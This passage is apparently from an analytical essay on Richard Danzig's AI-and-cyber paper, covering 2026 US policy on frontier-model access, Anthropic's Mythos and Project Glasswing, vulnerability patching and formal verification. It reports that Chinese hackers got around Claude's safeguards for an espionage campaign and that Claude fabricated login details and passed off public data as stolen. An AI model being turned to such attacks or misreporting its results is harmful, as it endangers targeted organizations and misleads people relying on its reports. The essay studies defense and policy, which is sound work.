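
President Trump signed a much milder measure on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention Danzig, and its similarity to his proposal is not evidence that he influenced it.

Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars using these provisions to create a mandatory license. Other provisions set up a clearinghouse for finding flaws and distributing patches, and direct CISA, the civilian cybersecurity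 agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools.

The order's 30 days are not directly comparable with Danzig's 120, because his period would end when the model is released. The order's period ends when the trusted partners get access, and the public may have to wait longer.

The government changed its plans several times. In May the White House economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the planned review to approving "an FDA drug", and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, backed away from that comparison the same day, according to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump withdrew that draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it.

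The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The two agencies judged its cyber capabilities significantly below those of the leading models. Such tests show the government what a model can do, but they do not give the military or power grid operators time to use the model first.

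The government's next steps were less voluntary. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign, so it suspended access generally (Paul, Weiss, 2026). Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch 12 days later, on July 8.

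Danzig expected regulation to follow if cooperation failed. In this case officials used both cooperation and regulation within weeks, without a new law. Just Security had argued that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system unless an existing statute or a new act of Congress authorized it. A general 120-day rule would face the same obstacle. Export controls let the Commerce Department act against particular models, but did not set a uniform period that companies could plan for.

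### Who should get early access

Many specialists think the government is concentrating on the wrong users. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI will help defenders only if the country quickly deploys it to them, widely and safely. FAI's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* regrets the cut from 90 days to 30, and describes the May draft as giving early access to both federal agencies and the defenders of critical infrastructure. But BGR describes the 90 days as a period of government access before other partners got the model. If BGR is right, the cut is better for a hospital, which would get the model two months sooner.

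The argument for wider access is strongest where attackers already have something nearly as good. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older models, including some that anyone can download, to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. Lawfare concluded that a skilled person with an old model is not far behind a novice with a new one, so 90 days of restricted access would probably achieve less than hoped. Looking for bugs that somebody has already found may be easier than finding them first, so the test may overstate what the old models can do. The result is still a problem for Danzig, because restrictions would mostly hold back amateurs, while the foreign intelligence services that concern him have their own experts.

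Wider access is risky because every additional user might leak the model or misuse it. That is a good reason to begin with organizations that can protect the model and have flaws to fix, such as software suppliers and power companies, but not to limit access to the government. War on the Rocks adds that sudden American restrictions push customers toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and not far behind. A fixed period would at least be predictable, though 120 days would give those customers longer to look elsewhere.

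### Who watches the government

Other critics worry more about who controls the delay than about the delay itself. The administration finished its framework for model reviews in August but did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still secret on October 13. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, which leaves small companies unable to prepare for rules that only their larger competitors have read.

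Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which makes the case most forcefully. He imagines the White House accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but the secrecy would make real ones hard to detect, and a judge had already found that the government retaliated unlawfully against one AI company. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to define a temporary power to restrict such models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

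Danzig raised the same problem himself when he asked ChinaTalk "who guards the guardians?" and admitted that he had no satisfying set of answers. He takes some comfort from allies such as Britain, which study the risks independently, and from foreign competitors, whose existence limits what Washington can do. Neither would help an American company that the White House had singled out. A law that set the same published period for every developer would protect that company better than the present system does, because officials would have less room to favor particular companies. But it would also make the government the only user of the country's most capable models for four months at a time. The length of the period and the oversight of what officials do during it therefore matter as much as whether the rule is voluntary.

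## How others judge the argument, and what has happened since

Danzig's paper has had a warm reception from a small audience. The notes to ChinaTalk's interview, *Richard Danzig on Cyber and AI*, call him a "national treasure" and the paper "excellent". Jordan Schneider, one of the hosts, admired how Danzig wrote about events as they happened while looking for what would still be true in five or ten years. Published reviews and citations are hard to find, so most of the evidence on whether he was right comes from people who were working on the same questions but were not responding to his paper.

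The ChinaTalk reader who had noticed Danzig's caution about exploitation made the most pointed comment. The reader thinks Danzig's record of foresight will hold up against anyone's, but was struck on rereading the paper by how much had changed in a few months. If Schneider is right that Danzig writes for the long term, the paper's account of what AI could do in mid-2025 was likely to be the first part to become outdated.

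### How fast AI learned to exploit flaws

Anthropic discovered the Chinese spying campaign in mid-September 2025, two months after Danzig's paper appeared, when it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. Claude carried out most of each operation, including the exploitation that Danzig had considered hardest for AI.

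Although Claude did much of the work, the group got into only a small number of its roughly thirty targets, and Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a stolen secret. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defense and so gains from alarm about attacks. But Anthropic also admitted that spies had got around its safeguards, which makes its account easier to believe.

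The campaign is good evidence for Danzig's claim that the advantage goes to whoever uses a model first, even if someone else built it. An American company had made the tool, but Chinese hackers were the ones using it on this scale. America's lead in developing models did not protect the organizations they broke into.

Less than seven months later, Anthropic had a model that it would not release to the public. Its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times without catching the problem. The model found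 nearly all of these flaws, and wrote many of the exploits, without human direction. Anthropic attributes this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If so, other companies that build models better at programming should expect those models to be better at hacking too, even if the companies don't intend it.

Outside testers also saw a large jump in ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the British AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two months before Mythos. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the models' abilities may differ by less than a factor of ten.

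The reported number of flaws is also somewhat too high. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) as serious. People had checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The security company VulnCheck has also questioned the severity ratings. It describes one batch of findings that included three false positives, one ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability, and notes that a real flaw may be in a part of the program that no attacker can reach. At the 62% rate, Anthropic could still expect nearly 3,900 serious flaws from this one search.

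METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers a broader measure of progress. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the machine-written summary of Danzig's paper, he cited a success rate below 10% on tasks longer than four hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

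Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it more than triples in six months, the time Danzig took to write his paper, and grows about tenfold in a year:

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

A department that took a year to approve a model would then start work with a tenth of the horizon available to a rival that had not waited.

These tasks are mostly software work, and few are hacking tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer. An intruder in an unfamiliar network is also a newcomer, but a technician working out whether a patch will disrupt the hospital's billing system relies on years of local knowledge. The figure of 27 hours therefore probably overstates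 what AI can do for defenders more than what it can do for attackers.

### A head start that a company arranged

Anthropic used its lead to help defenders. Eleven other organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, joined Project Glasswing at the start to search their own software with Mythos Preview, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

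Glasswing is the closest test so far of Danzig's argument, with a company in the role he wanted the government to take. The first partners had the model for at least nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9. That is about half the 120 days Danzig proposed. The power and water companies that joined in June had about a week, though any safeguards that stopped the public from using Fable 5 for hacking would have extended their lead.

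Estimates of how long it would take rivals to catch up vary widely. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, although OpenAI had already come close on benchmarks within weeks. CSIS reports that, according to most assessments, China either already has such capabilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year. Defenders cannot tell which estimate is right until it is too late to act on it, so they have to plan for the shorter one.

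### Who gains, and when

Danzig's decision not to predict whether attackers or defenders will win seems sensible given the research. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, adds 48 more about the character of cyber conflict, and considers how each might change as AI improves. It concludes that the field has too many aspects for a single answer.

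Defenders may not benefit equally from AI. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article predicts a long-term advantage for defenders, largely because of their access to data. Models tend to improve with more data, so the largest organizations gain most from automated defense, and security companies that collect data from thousands of customers gain a further edge. A single hospital has little such data and has to buy protection from a company that has more. The National Academies report gives a more hopeful outlook for overstretched security teams, which could use AI to spot intrusions, repair flaws and respond to incidents. If the benefits are uneven, a country's defenders could gain on average while many of its hospitals and town governments became less safe.

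There is more agreement about the near future, and most of it supports Danzig's emphasis on timing. In March 2026, the security specialists Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos told Otto that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them and that most organizations were unprepared (Otto 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). In June, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models capable of overwhelming the defenses of governments and businesses were months away (Regan 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). More than 100 signatories of an open letter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, said hospitals and companies could soon be at risk (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that defenders would buy, so their warnings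 deserve some suspicion, but the intelligence agencies do not sell such models.

Other specialists think the alarm has gone too far. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports experts' view that established security measures can largely control the danger. Anthropic itself similarly advises defenders to install updates faster, choose stricter default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep thorough logs, and it admits that none of this is new. The two camps mostly agree about what works but disagree about whether enough organizations will do it in time. Decades of experience support Danzig's pessimism on that institutional question.

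### When fixing is slower than finding

Danzig assumes that a side with a short lead can use it to patch its own systems. Glasswing's early results only partly support this. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. But by May 22, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 (14 percent) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it was still working to report. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

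Anthropic gives two reasons for caution about the 14 percent. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before anyone publishes a flaw, and some maintainers patch without announcing it, so the true number was probably higher. Anthropic also says that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slowest cases and will rise as those are patched.

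Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model less skilled at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer elsewhere to read a report and agree. This fits Danzig's idea of assimilation well, since the organizations with the weaker model patched more flaws because they had the staff and authority to act on what it found.

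A published patch can even make a slow organization less safe for a while. Suppose the imaginary hospital installs every patch 30 days after publication, and attackers need 20 days to work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it repairs. The hospital is exposed to each flaw for 10 days. If AI reduces the attackers' 20 days to one, the exposure grows to 29 days. And if the hospital's supplier uses AI to find and patch five times as many flaws, the hospital goes from 10 days of exposure to

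5 × 29 = 145

days, counting each flaw separately. The factor of five is realistic, since Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

Leaving software flaws alone would be safer only until attackers could find them. Once attackers have a model as good as the supplier's, they can find a flaw without waiting for a patch to reveal it, and if the supplier has left the flaw alone, a hospital using the software has no patch to install. Finding flaws first is still the better course, but how much a country gains from it depends heavily on the organizations that are slowest to install patches. Danzig's remedies concentrate on the Pentagon, which can do little about those organizations.

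Patching quickly also carries risks. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. But organizations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and patching can itself cause glitches. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. The NSA outage is only one incident, and officials have disclosed little about it. Still, if patching can disable systems at the agency that protects the government's most sensitive networks, a hospital has good reason to delay a patch until it has tested it against its billing system.

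Danzig wished he had given more space to formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, which could reduce the number of patches needed. Tests try only particular inputs, and five million of them missed the one that would have exposed the FFmpeg flaw. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, so it could establish that no name entered on the hospital's booking page, however long, would overflow the memory set aside for it. The difficulty has been the labor required. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system.

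In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. In some cases, Claude first patched bugs it had found. Anthropic did the work with its partner Theorem.

The proofs are narrower than one might expect from the number 123. One of them, for a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, shows that test programs built from the library and doing one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of error, and no proof about software stops an employee from giving away a password. Within those limits, verification is the strongest support for Danzig's belief that some gains outlast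 the lead that produced them. Unlike a patch, which removes one known flaw, a proof rules out a whole class of flaws in a piece of code, including any that a rival's better model could otherwise find later. Programmers have to redo the proof when they change the code, but this is much less work than it was for seL4 if a model can write the proof.

### How much is at stake

All this would matter less if cyberattacks could do only limited damage, which has mostly been true so far. Exactly a year after Danzig's paper, RAND published Michael Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) in the same series. Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, observes that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, meaning able to cause broad and lasting effects on a country, but that governments have nearly always used them for smaller,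 tactical purposes. He gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, their own secrecy rules get in the way, and they lack enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale.

Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts, which he considers the tightest of the three limits. The 2025 espionage campaign supports him on this point but provides less evidence about the other two limits. The hackers were stealing information, which leaves more room for error than trying to shut down a power grid at a chosen hour, and even so their model gave them false reports of what it had obtained.

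If AI supplies the labor before it improves prediction, governments will be able to attack far more targets without knowing much better what the attacks will do. That would be bad for the deterrence Danzig has in mind, because a government that plants exploits to discourage a war wants its opponent to expect serious but limited harm. If the planted code might do almost nothing, or might spread to hospitals by accident, the threat is hard to believe and dangerous to carry out. Secrecy rules are a different kind of obstacle. They are part of the bureaucracy, so a government could change them without AI, and better AI will not remove them.

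The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, instead emphasizes basic security practices, which he considers critical because AI has exposed long-standing problems more than it has created new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). This warning is more useful to the hospital, because patching its booking page stops both a criminal with an old tool and a foreign service with a new model.

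Sulmeyer's concern calls for more than good basic security, which lowers the number of successful attacks but doesn't prepare anyone for many of them on one day. Hospitals, power companies and military bases would all need to keep working with some of their computers down at the same time, when outside help would be scarce. Danzig had asked for much the same in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*.
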